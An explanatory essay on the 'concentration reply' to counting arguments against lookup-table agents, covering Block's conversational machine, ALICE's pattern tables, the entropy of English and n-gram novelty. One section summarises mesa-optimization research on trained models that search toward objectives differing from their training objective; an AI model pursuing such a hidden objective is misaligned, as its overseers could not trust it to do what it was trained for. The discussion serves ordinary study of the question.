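# Effective state-space concentration as a reply to combinatorial arguments against lookup tables

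## How does counting histories lead to the claim that capable agents must search?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a person at a keyboard. The simplest design for an agent is a lookup table, a list that pairs every situation with a response. Such a table could in principle reproduce any behaviour, but for almost any interesting task it would be larger than the universe. Some writers conclude that capable agents can't be looking up their responses and must be working them out. The strongest version of the argument says they do this by searching through options. People who give the concentration reply think this argument counts the wrong thing, because the situations an agent actually meets may be few, or simple, or alike in what they call for, and then a much smaller table might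 do.

### The terms, in one small game

A prize is behind either the left door or the right door and stays there. At each of 20 steps, a dial shows the player a digit from 0 to 9, and high digits come up somewhat more often when the prize is on the left. Given the prize's location, the readings are independent. After each reading, the player bets left, bets right or passes. A correct bet wins a dollar, an incorrect one costs two, and the player learns the results only at the end.

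The *history* at any moment is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each history. A *lookup table* is a policy stored as separate entries, each pairing a key (here, a history) with a response, and using it requires no computation beyond finding the key. The game has 10 possible readings at the first step, 100 possible sequences of readings by the second and 10^20 by the twentieth. The player's bets don't add to the count, because a fixed policy determines each bet from the readings so far. With the shorter histories included, the table has about 1.1 × 10^20 entries. At one byte per entry, the table for this simple game would fill about 110 million one-terabyte drives.

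The environment is *partially observed* because the player never sees the prize, only a dial that hints at it. A *belief state* is the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states, given its history. In this game it is one number, the probability that the prize is on the left. If the dial shows a digit that is twice as likely with the prize on the left as on the right, the odds that the prize is on the left double. *Search* means generating and comparing candidate actions or plans at run time by some criterion. A player who searches would use the current belief to calculate the expected winnings from each of the three options, then pick the option with the largest. That needs a few lines of code, which would work unchanged if the game ran for 2,000 steps.

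Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, count the entries a lookup table would need. If P is the number of possible observations at each step and T is the number of steps in the agent's life, the table has P + P^2 + … + P^T entries. They estimate that a table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. An automated taxi with one camera takes in about 27 megabytes a second, and the number of possible histories for an hour's drive has more than 200 billion digits. They call the table-driven design "doomed to failure" because the table would be too large to store, a designer would not have time to write it, and an agent could not learn all its entries from experience. Even if the table were small enough to build, the designer would have no guidance about what to put in it.

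### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used the most famous lookup table in philosophy to argue against a theory of intelligence, not to propose a machine. The theory holds that conversational intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The Turing test probes this capacity by having a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and decide whether it is a person or a machine.

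Block imagines a team of programmers with unlimited time to prepare a machine for an hour-long test. They write one sensible reply to every opening remark the judge could make, then one to everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The result is a tree that branches only at the judge's turns, with an enormous number of branches at each. At run time, the machine follows the branch that matches the judge's words and prints the reply stored there. It could respond sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns.

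He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* accordingly treats the machine as a case about what is *logically* sufficient for having a mind. Critics have addressed the same question. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), for instance, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Nobody in this dispute was asking what evolution or training would be likely to produce.

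Block anticipated the size problem. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 strings. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He also distinguishes between avoiding exponential growth altogether and postponing it for as long as the task lasts, and points out that human brains may well only postpone it.

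### How big the table is

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives the most explicit estimate of the lookup table's size, to convey how large it is. The judge may type up to 500 characters per turn, using 94 visible keyboard characters and the space, so a single turn allows 95^500 strings, about 7.3 × 10^988.

Nearly all of those are gibberish, so he limits the judge to 85 words drawn from the 10,000 most common, with some allowance for punctuation and for invented words such as names. By his admittedly very crude estimate, this leaves 3.3 × 10^367 possibilities. Filling 85 slots from 10,000 words already gives 10^340. He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to stop applying. So the first node of Block's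 tree, before the machine has replied, already has more branches than the observable universe has cubic Planck lengths.

An interview runs to about 50 exchanges. The machine has only one reply to each input, so its turns add no branching, and the size of the whole tree is the one-turn figure raised to the 50th power. McDermott gives this as about 10^17,500 nodes. Multiplying the exponents, 367 × 50, gives 10^18,350, but the difference of 850 orders of magnitude doesn't affect the argument. The figure is this large because McDermott requires the table to be exhaustive, with no shortcuts.

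Even under more modest assumptions, the table is far too large to build. Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT*, on the site Read the Sequences, allows only twenty remarks of ten words each, drawn from the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English, and still gets 7.6 × 10^585 entries. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gets 10^400 for a conversation of just 100 words with a 10,000-word vocabulary. The tables are this large because the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Cutting the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 850 reduces the exponent by only about a quarter.

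### From size to mechanism

*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) moves straight from these numbers to a claim about minds: no table could pass the Turing test in practice, humans do pass it, so the human mind is not a lookup table. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) takes the same step much more carefully and shows what the step requires.

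He starts with sampling. Suppose a judge tries k conversational challenges, drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones, and the subject replies sensibly to more than three quarters. If the subject could handle fewer than half of all possible challenges, the probability of such a result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 challenges and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A good score is therefore very strong evidence that the subject can handle far more challenges than those in the sample. A subject that relied on memory alone would need stored replies for at least half of everything the judge might have said, and the number of replies needed grows exponentially with the length of the test.

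Shieber then asks when storage runs out. Allowing one bit for every Planck-sized cell, he calculates that the accessible universe could hold at most 10^184 bits, and he rounds this up to 10^200 to be generous. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is roughly 670, so once a test carries 670 bits, its possible versions outnumber the bits available to store replies. English text carries about one bit per character, so the limit is 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. If his storage estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would rise to about 800 words. Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might hold the tapes. Shieber answers with the holographic bound from quantum gravity, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. This bound lowers the total to about 10^120 bits.

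Shieber uses one bit per character because English is so predictable, whereas a character picked at random from McDermott's keyboard would carry about 6.6 bits. His count therefore already excludes the gibberish that makes up most strings, and the table still doesn't fit. But his argument does depend on a judge who samples evenly from everything that could be said. A subject that coped only with the conversations people tend to have would fail that judge's test, though it might never be caught out by anyone else.

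The conclusion also establishes only that the subject has not memorized its replies, not what it does instead. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes how some philosophers filled this gap when replying to John Searle, whose Chinese Room thought experiment purports to show that a program could pass the Turing test and understand nothing. They argued that Searle gets his intuition by inviting people to picture something as simple as a giant lookup table. If a *compact* program behaved the same way, they said, the only way to explain its compactness would be to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but takes no side on whether it settles anything about sentience. He also sees little hope of proving any serious lower bound on the time or memory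 that the Turing test requires. So this step is a fairly good inference to the best explanation, but it has not been proved.

### From mechanism to search

The argument still needs a step from reasoning to search, in the sense of comparing candidates at run time. That step comes from AI safety, where it matters because a system that searches may be searching for the wrong thing. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that itself runs a search toward an objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training. The *base optimizer* is the training process that selects the policy, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its error. Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal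 structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for anything, because its designer did the searching. A lookup table doesn't search either. Hubinger and colleagues write that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

They give two main reasons why training might favour search. The first is compression. Written out turn by turn, the route through a long maze takes up a lot of space, while a general routine for solving mazes is short. A base optimizer with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore arrive at the general solver even if it only ever trained on one maze. The second is generalization. Search works out an action for the case in hand, including cases that never came up in training, whereas a set of tuned heuristics has to be right in advance. (They add a toy model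 in which every instance of the environment needs its own policy, and search pays better as the instances multiply.)

Put together, the argument from counting to search goes like this:

1. The number of possible histories is the number of cases a capable policy must handle.
2. For any rich task that number is so large that no physical table could hold an entry for each.
3. So a capable agent's policy must be far more compact than a full table.
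4. Training favours compact policies.
5. Search is compact, and it handles new cases.
6. So training on varied tasks favours policies that search.

Premise 2 is arithmetic and hard to dispute. Premise 4 is plausible, though Hubinger and colleagues say it is less clear how far realistic training selects for mesa-optimizers, and they expect a penalty on running time to select against them. Premise 5 is true of search, but also of other methods. A short multiplication routine replaces a table of any size and handles numbers it has never been given before, without weighing candidate answers. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and senses only its location and whether there is dirt there. Three if-then rules that ignore the past reduce its 4^T possible histories to four cases. So getting from 3 to 6 requires a further reason to think that rules like these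 are sometimes inadequate. Chess and Go are the best evidence for this.

The concentration reply targets premise 1, which is usually unstated even though the combinatorial argument depends mostly on it. The premise is false in the dial game. The readings are independent, so two histories with the same digits in a different order leave the player with the same belief and call for the same bet. Ignoring order reduces the 10^20 full-length histories to 10,015,005 cases, few enough to store on a phone. A player who plays only a thousand games will meet at most 20,000 histories, including partial ones, though nobody can say beforehand which ones.

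## What does the concentration reply claim, and who has made it?

The dial game gives two reasons for thinking the count too high, but only one helps anyone build a table. Ignoring the order of the digits lets one entry serve many histories. Knowing that a player will meet only a few histories doesn't help someone who has to write the entries in advance, because any history might come up. Every agent with a long enough life meets only a tiny fraction of its possible histories. The table can shrink only if that fraction is predictable, is simple, or calls for the same responses repeatedly.

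These are separate claims, though people who make the concentration reply often run them together:

- (a) A few histories carry most of the probability, and somebody could list them in advance.
- (b) The states an agent reaches lie near a low-dimensional surface. That is, a few numbers are enough to say where the agent is, even if its sensors report thousands.
- (c) Many different histories call for the same behaviour.

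### Each claim without the others

Imagine a clerk who receives strings of 20 digits and has to give the correct answer to each. There are 10^20 possible strings, and each has its own answer, unrelated to the rest. Suppose that 99% of the strings that arrive come from a list of 100, which somebody once drew at random, and that the other 1% could be anything. Then claim (a) holds, and a table with 100 entries is right 99% of the time. Claim (c) fails, because no two strings share an answer. Claim (b) fails too, because the 100 strings are scattered all over the space of possible strings. (One could draw a curve through any 100 points, but describing the curve would take about as much room as the list.)

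Only (b) holds for a controller that sets a valve using 20 thermometers spaced along a metal bar. A heater warms one end, and once the bar settles, the heater's temperature fixes all 20 readings, so they lie along a single curve in a 20-dimensional space. If every temperature in the heater's range is equally likely, no short list of exact readings covers a noticeable share of the cases, so (a) fails. If each temperature calls for a slightly different valve setting, (c) fails as well. A small table still works if similar temperatures call for similar valve settings, because with 100 entries spread evenly over the range, the nearest entry is never off by more than half a percent of the range.

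Claim (c) can also hold alone. Suppose all 10^20 strings are equally likely, so that no digit can be inferred from the rest, and the clerk must say whether the digits add up to an even or an odd number. Claims (a) and (b) both fail, but the clerk only has to track whether the running total is even or odd. A table with 20 entries (two running states times ten possible digits) gives the new state after each digit. Two histories of the same length whose totals are both even are *decision-equivalent*, meaning that the same continuation of the policy is right after either, whatever happens next.

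Each saving has a different drawback. The clerk with the list of 100 gets 1% of the strings wrong, and would get nearly all of them wrong if an opponent chose the strings. The controller is almost always slightly off. The clerk who tracks odd and even never makes a mistake, but has to do a little work on every digit to know which entry to consult. A function that turns a history into a shorter key in this way is called a *feature map*, and much of the disagreement over the concentration reply is about how much computation the feature map may do before the system stops being a lookup table.

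Roboticists have relied on (b), by compressing a robot's belief states into a few coordinates. Writers on conversation, starting with Block, have relied on (a) and (c).

### Block's concession

Block insists that his machine only had to be logically possible, but he also suggests that a smaller variant might be possible in a much more ordinary sense. He designed the original to converse perfectly, which is more than anyone expects of a human. People misread sentences and get bored. Some talk without listening, respond by free association, or complain about how long the test is taking. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by with a fairly small number of trees and a "bag of tricks" from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions.

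He adds that such tricks "merely postpone, but do not avoid the inevitable combinatorial explosion". For a long enough test, the machine would be so large that adding to it would make it collapse into a black hole. But he thinks engineers may be able to simulate human conversation without reaching that point.

Block's concession is real but vague, because he gives no estimate of how much the tricks could save. Most of the savings would come from setting a low standard for the conversation. If the machine may blather on regardless of what the judge typed, then a million different remarks can get the same reply, and claim (c) holds for all of them. Whether two histories count as alike depends on how good the behaviour has to be, so the more a critic demands of a conversation, the fewer histories can share an entry.

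### Wallace's count

Richard Wallace, a computer scientist who liked robots that run on very few rules, spent years building something close to what Block had imagined. In 1995 he put a chatbot called ALICE on the web and began to read what people typed to it. According to the New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002), visitors kept asking the same few questions, such as where ALICE lived and what it looked like. Wallace came to believe that a few thousand statements make up most of everyday talk, and that about 40,000 stored responses would be enough to answer 95% of what people said.

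This conflicted with the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that a speaker has, on average, about ten sensible choices for each next word, which makes about 10^20 possible sentences of up to 20 words. In *History of Alice*, Wallace calls this figure "way off". About 2,000 words covered 95% of the first words that people typed to ALICE. There were just under two choices on average for the second word, and fewer for each further word. Wallace doesn't calculate a total, but two choices for every word from the second to the twentieth would give 2,000 × 2^19, or about a billion, inputs of 20 words, which is about a hundred billion times fewer than Pinker's figure.

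The two counts don't really conflict, because Pinker counted what people could sensibly say and Wallace counted what they did say. Wallace's figure for the later words is also weaker evidence than it seems. In any finite log of inputs, the number of choices falls towards one because long openings rarely occur twice. Suppose a log contains ten million inputs made of words drawn at random from a list of 2,000, so that the inputs are as unconcentrated as possible. Each two-word opening in the log would still have only about 2.7 different continuations on average, and each three-word opening almost exactly one. The average of two also seems to give rare first words the same weight as common ones. Wallace mentions that "I" and "you" have many possible second words, and those are presumably among the most common first words.

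A better test is whether entries written from old conversations fit new ones. In a 2002 Slashdot interview, *Alicebot Creator Dr. Richard Wallace Expounds*, Wallace says that almost everything people typed to ALICE fell into one of about 45,000 categories. But many of these categories cover an unlimited number of sentences, so the figure reflects both claim (a), that people repeat themselves, and claim (c), that different remarks can get the same reply. Working out how much each contributes requires knowing how the program worked.

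### How ALICE found a reply

Each category pairs a pattern with a template. The pattern is a sequence of words, possibly with wildcards that stand for one or more words, and the template holds the reply. The program keeps all its patterns in a single tree in which every branch is a word or wildcard. Patterns that begin with the same words share their first branches, and each template sits at the end of its pattern's path. To answer an input, the program goes down the tree one word at a time. At each step it tries a high-priority wildcard first, then the exact word, then an ordinary wildcard. If it reaches a dead end, it backs up and tries the next option. A pattern consisting of one ordinary wildcard matches any input that no other pattern matches.

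Wallace describes this as a highly restricted form of depth-first search. The program looks for a stored pattern that fits the words and takes the first one it finds. It never compares two replies to see which would be better, so it isn't search in the sense that matters for mesa-optimizers.

Templates can also contain reductions, which rewrite the input and look it up again. If a user types "Do you know who Socrates is?", the input matches the pattern DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS, and the wildcard picks up the name. The template then sends the program back to the top of the tree to look up WHO IS SOCRATES, which has the answer. Other reductions turn "hi", "howdy" and "hola" into HELLO, or correct "your" to "you're". Some split off a leading "yes" and handle the rest separately, and some discard everything but a keyword such as "mother".

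Reductions save so much space because ALICE needs only one entry for each phrasing and one for each person, while an exhaustive table needs one for every combination. With 100 ways of asking who somebody is and 1,000 people to ask about, ALICE needs about 1,100 entries and an exhaustive table needs 100,000. Together, the wildcards and reductions amount to a feature map that Wallace and his volunteers wrote by hand.

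The program also had a little memory. A pattern could include the program's previous sentence, so it could answer "yes" differently after "Do you like movies?" than after anything else. Templates could save a user's name, or a record of whom "he" referred to. But Wallace found that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that a suitable reply depends only on the latest remark. He compares this with how he handled talk about sports, which he doesn't follow. When asked whether he had seen the game last night, he would say, "No, who won?" He doesn't extend the claim to highly structured talk, such as in courtrooms and classrooms.

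Statelessness shrinks the table far more than a limit of 45,000 categories does, because it stops the table from growing exponentially with the length of the conversation. Having fewer categories only slows that growth. Suppose that everything people say does fall into 45,000 categories, but that the right reply depends on the whole conversation. Over 50 exchanges this gives 45,000^50 histories, or about 10^233, which is far too many to store. If only the latest remark matters, 45,000 entries are enough for a conversation of any length. If the program's previous reply matters too, the table needs at most 45,000 × 45,000 entries, about two billion, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

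Claim (a) was useful mainly for deciding which entries to write. People's inputs roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Wallace collected the inputs that had matched only a pattern with a wildcard, took the most common ones, and wrote new patterns that were one word more specific. He had about 41,000 categories when he described the method, and a typical run of the server used only a few thousand of them. Stern (2005), in *CAN YOU SPEAK ABOUT*, reported that the ALICE developers were selling a list of the 10,000 most common inputs, compiled from ten years of conversations, for $999.

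### How well it worked

In 2000, 2001 and 2004, ALICE won the bronze medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test. The medal goes to the program that the judges find most human-like, even if it doesn't pass for a person. In 2001, ten judges spent about 15 minutes at each of ten terminals, eight run by programs and two by humans. One judge ranked ALICE above one of the humans. To win the silver medal, a program had to rank above half of the humans in the judges' scores.

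People who didn't know that they were in a test were much easier to convince. The New York Times reported that users who came across ALICE without being told it was a program always took it for a person, and that its average conversation had grown from three or four exchanges to 20. Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, concludes that it does pass the Turing test, at least "for some of the people some of the time". That seems fair, and it is roughly what claim (a) would predict. A table written from ordinary chat does well with people who are making ordinary chat. (Wallace concedes that what they type also depends on the bot they are typing to.)

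Even there, the table lacked specific replies to some inputs. Wallace says in his essay that a "significant percentage" of inputs usually match only the final catch-all, which changes the subject with a randomly chosen line, such as a question about the user's age or favourite film. In a comment on Stern's post, he put the share at about 2–5%, depending on the bot. If unmatched inputs occur independently, between a third and two-thirds of 20-exchange conversations would contain at least one.

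This figure also understates how often the program had nothing useful to offer, because many other patterns are nearly as vague as the catch-all. Anything that began "I need help" got the reply "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?", whether the user wanted help with installing Linux or with a marriage. That reply just about works as small talk, but people who want help with these problems need different answers, and a table that merges their requests gives neither of them a useful one.

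The contest transcripts show how ALICE failed when a judge expected more. In *A.L.I.C.E*, Shah (2006) compared ALICE's four conversations in the 2004 contest with those of the hidden humans who were talking to the same judges. One judge mentioned that he was visiting Dr Loebner but lived in New Jersey. ALICE answered that it had no idea where that was, then asked about "your life in visiting Dr Loebner but you live in New Jersey". A wildcard seems to have picked up a whole clause where the template needed a place name. Another judge, confused, pointed out that they had been talking about robots, and ALICE replied with a joke about how people spell "hmm". A person would have gone back to talking about robots, but a program that treats each remark on its own doesn't keep track of the topic.

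In three of the four pairings, the human's turns were also much longer on average than ALICE's, such as 26 words to 9 with one judge. Shah says ALICE had about 80,000 stimulus-response pairs, nearly double the number Wallace had given in 2002. That doesn't quite fit the idea that people only say about 45,000 kinds of thing. Two years later, judges talked to that year's programs for 25 minutes each, and one of them, Kevin Warwick, said in MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006) that the programs couldn't keep a conversation flowing for very long. He saw little progress since he last judged in 2001.

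Both sides have complained that the Loebner contest was unfair. Wallace notes that the judges know they are there to unmask programs, so they are more aggressive than people in ordinary conversation. McDermott complains of the opposite, that the organisers chose naive judges, asked them not to probe too sharply and usually gave them only five minutes. The interviews in at least two of the years when ALICE won were much longer. McDermott found the programs "ridiculously easy to expose" and thought they had no grasp of the topic. Both agree that the result depends heavily on who is asking the questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to quote a single figure for how much of conversation a table can cover.

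### McDermott's rule against shortcuts

McDermott replies with the rule that anyone who argues from Block's machine must mean the full, exhaustive table. He illustrates it with a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and warns that he will ask for it later. The exhaustive tree needs one complete set of branches for Pradeep, another for Michio, another for Fred and so on, all identical except for the name. A programmer would want to keep one set and save the name in a register, a labelled slot in memory. The rule forbids this and every similar device, so it also excludes ALICE.

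The first of his two reasons is that tricks of this kind make little difference to the size of the tree, and the arithmetic supports this. If the judge introduced a new name, from a list of 10,000, in each of 50 exchanges, registers would make the tree smaller by a factor of 10^200, which still leaves about 10^17,300 of McDermott's 10^17,500 nodes. Most of the size comes from treating every new wording, and every combination of earlier remarks, as a separate case. ALICE avoided that by merging wordings and forgetting earlier remarks, which made it quite easy to catch out.

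The second reason is that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If any programming technique counts as a trick, then every program that could ever pass the test is an exhaustive table plus some tricks, and Block's example no longer shows anything about unintelligent machines. According to McDermott, nobody has proposed a realistic way to make the tree much smaller without serious AI research into how syntax, meaning and context interact and how speakers move between topics. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have an "almost exhaustive" program that avoids these problems and still passes.

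This is a convincing reply to Block, who needed a machine so simple that nobody would credit it with intelligence. Each clever shortcut makes the machine's lack of intelligence less obvious. McDermott also argues that even the full table might count as intelligent, because an automatic process could in principle produce it from a working model of a mind. The concentration reply is also a good answer to anyone who thinks a bigger ALICE would have passed, since the transcripts give no evidence that it would.

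But the concentration reply requires only that the small table work without generating and comparing options at run time. The table doesn't have to be trivial or stupid, and building it can take AI research. A register doesn't compare anything, and neither does a rule that turns "howdy" into "hello". If serious research on syntax and context led to a program with a million such rules and no search, McDermott could fairly say that it was no longer Block's machine, but the argument from counting to search would still have failed. Language models now converse far better than any program McDermott had seen in 2013, so a machine of feasible size can clearly converse well. But nobody made them by trimming an exhaustive tree, and fitting on real hardware doesn't settle whether they search.

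So the rule mostly doesn't address the concentration reply, but the demand behind it is still fair. Anyone who says that a small table is enough has to say what computes the key, because the difficulty may have moved into that computation. For example, a table with one entry for each possible move, keyed on "the best move in this position", would be enough to play perfect chess, but finding the key would require all of the search.

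## How many histories carry most of the probability?

Claim (a) avoids that problem because it needs no clever key. The table can match whole histories word for word if a few of them carry most of the probability and somebody can list them. The number of histories needed to cover most of the probability depends on how unpredictable each step is.

### Typical histories

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and somebody tosses it 1,000 times. There are 2^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^301, but the result will almost always have about 900 heads and 100 tails. Each sequence with exactly 900 heads has a probability of 0.9^900 × 0.1^100, which is about 2^−469. Sequences with about 900 heads have a total probability close to 1, so there must be about 2^469 of them, or 10^141.

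The coin produces an average of 0.469 bits of new information per toss. This is its *entropy rate*, written h. A fair coin's entropy rate is one bit per toss, and a two-headed coin's is zero. In English, each letter depends on the letters before it, so the entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next letter given all the earlier ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that about 2^(hT) histories of length T carry nearly all the probability when T is large. This result holds for any source whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from any one long run.

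A table with far fewer than 2^(hT) entries covers almost none of the probability, even if it holds the most likely histories. For the coin, a table of the 10^24 most likely histories would cover less than one part in 10^31 of the probability.

To estimate the entropy of English, Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a subject guess the next letter of a text, again and again until the guess was right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses needed, he calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting only the 26 letters and the space. McDermott's judge can type 500 characters in a turn, so the number of different turns comes out as follows:

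| What counts as a possible turn | Number of turns |
|---|---|
| Any string of keyboard characters | 10^988 |
| Common words in any order | 10^367 |
| Typical English at 1.3 bits per character | 5 × 10^195 |
| Typical English at 1 bit per character | 3 × 10^150 |
| Typical English at 0.6 bits per character | 2 × 10^90 |

At one bit per character, concentration removes 838 orders of magnitude, but the table is still impossible. The lowest figure is ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it covers only one turn. An interview of 50 turns has about 2^25,000 typical histories, or 10^7,526.

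One bit may be too high for long texts, since a reader can learn from more than the last 100 letters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played Shannon's guessing game with four language models instead of people. They converted the probability each model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of one) into bits and averaged over tens of thousands of web texts, which gives an upper limit on the entropy. With 100 characters of context, their results are within Shannon's range. The results keep falling slowly as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off except, apparently, in poetry. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains the slow decline as a reader gradually working out the particular grammar behind a text.

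Scheibner and colleagues also discuss a conjecture by Hilberg that the entropy per character falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters so far. If true, this would greatly strengthen claim (a), but not enough to establish it. Suppose that English carries one bit at the hundredth character and follows Hilberg's curve. An interview with 25,000 characters from the judge would then carry about 3,150 bits instead of 25,000, which still leaves roughly 10^950 histories. The measured decline is also much slower than the early part of the curve would suggest.

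### What would make the table small enough

A very large but buildable table might have 10^15 entries, or about 2^50. It can hold all the typical histories only if a whole history carries no more than about 50 bits. At one bit per character, that is 50 characters of English, which is shorter than a typical sentence.

So the total entropy has to stop growing while it is still small, and a low entropy rate, or even one that falls towards zero, doesn't guarantee that. The total does stop growing in some environments. If a robot arm receives one of 1,000 kinds of part in the morning and then repeats the same motions all day, with perfect sensors, it has only 1,000 possible histories however long the day is. But with a little fresh noise, the total keeps growing. If each sensor reading adds a hundredth of a bit and the arm takes ten readings a second, the total passes 50 bits in less than seven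 minutes, including about ten bits from the choice of part.

The other way to avoid the problem is for the agent not to need to tell its long histories apart, as when ALICE answered only the latest remark. That solution relies on claim (c) rather than claim (a). Claim (a) can still reduce the number of entries for single remarks, or for whatever else the agent responds to at each step. For that purpose, the important quantity is how often the agent receives an input that isn't in the table.

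### The probability of a miss

The *missing mass* is the probability that the table has no entry for the next situation. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that it is roughly the share of past observations whose situation has occurred exactly once.

Suppose a log of 10,000 remarks includes 600 that appear only once. If one remark is picked at random, there is a 6% chance that it is one of those 600 and has no match among the other 9,999. The next remark from the same source has almost the same chance of having no match in the log.

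How much a bigger table helps depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. In many collections, the item at rank r has a frequency roughly proportional to r^(−a) for some a. If a is greater than 1, the missing mass, which is the total frequency of everything below the top M items, is proportional to M^(−(a−1)). At a = 2, doubling the table halves the missing mass. At a = 1.1, the missing mass is proportional to M^(−0.1), so halving it takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many entries. If a is 1 or less, the frequencies of an endless list would add up to infinity, so the list must end somewhere, and the rare items near the end carry a lot of the probability.

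The frequency of English words falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1. Shannon approximated the frequency of the word at rank r as 0.1/r. By this formula, the 83 most common words make up half of all running text, but it takes about 7,500 words to reach 95%. Longer sequences of words are much less repetitive.

### How often text repeats

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens of text that is close to a giant lookup table. The index sorts every position in the text by what follows it, so all occurrences of a given sequence are grouped together and no sequence needs its own stored entry. It takes up only seven bytes per token, yet it can look up at least two quadrillion different sequences.

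They tested the method using 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and emails, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. For each token of the test text, the program found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the collection, and predicted whatever had followed it there. It was right for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a version that used only the previous four tokens. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, the program was right more than three-quarters of the time, but the median run was only six tokens. So this table guesses the next token fairly well, but it usually uses only the last few words to do so.

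Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how much of a new text has appeared before. They indexed 334 billion tokens of the Pile and looked up 500 extracts, each up to 1,000 tokens, from Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's cutoff date. The share of sequences that were new rose from 5% at two tokens to 98% at ten tokens and practically 100% at 100 tokens. At an average point in these texts, the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the Pile was 4.74 tokens, or about 20 characters, and the longest match anywhere was 66 tokens.

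Merrill and colleagues got a very different result with the Pile's validation text, which its makers had set aside for testing. The average match there was about 30 tokens long, and 2.4% of the extracts occurred in full somewhere in the training text. They attributed this to duplicated documents. Anyone who tests a table on text from the collection that supplied its entries can easily conclude that people repeat themselves far more than they do.

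Entropy helps explain why the matches in new text are so short. A collection of 334 billion tokens, or about 2^38, can't contain most of the typical sequences that carry more than 38 bits. Merrill and colleagues assumed that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits each, and derived that nearly all sequences of 23 or more tokens should be new. On the same assumption, a collection 1,000 times larger would raise that threshold by ten bits, or only about six tokens.

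*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a bigger collection, the 4.6 trillion tokens of an open language model's full training data, for passages that match the model's replies. Most of the longest matching passages occur no more than ten times in that data.

Exact matching is a harsh test because new wording doesn't always mean a new situation. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages by people and by language models. To count as creative, an expression had to make sense, fit its context and seem original to the writer judging it. For the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording, about 91% of the judgements were "not creative". Much of what an exact-match table misses is therefore likely to be ordinary thoughts in unfamiliar words, or clumsy writing.

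But about a quarter of the expressions that the writers did find creative had less novel wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very common words but says something particular about the couple in the story. So a table keyed on wording will also sometimes treat a new situation as an old one.

Comparing texts by meaning would avoid some of these problems, but it doesn't remove all the novelty. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measured novelty this way and found that when language models write without a prompt, their text still becomes more novel as it gets longer.

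### How soon a chess game is new

Chess is a good test because players have strong reasons to repeat each other's openings, and it is easy to check whether a position has occurred before. *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings* (Blasius and Tönjes, 2007) counted how often each sequence of opening moves occurred in 1.4 million games. The frequencies followed a power law at every depth examined, but the tail became heavier as the games went on.

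Restated in terms of rank, their approximate formula is a = ln N / (d − 1), where N is the number of games and d is the number of half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). After 8 half-moves, a is about 2, so doubling the table halves the missing mass. After 14, a is about 1.1, and halving the missing mass takes at least 1,000 times as many entries. Beyond 15 half-moves, a falls below 1, and rare sequences make up most of the games.

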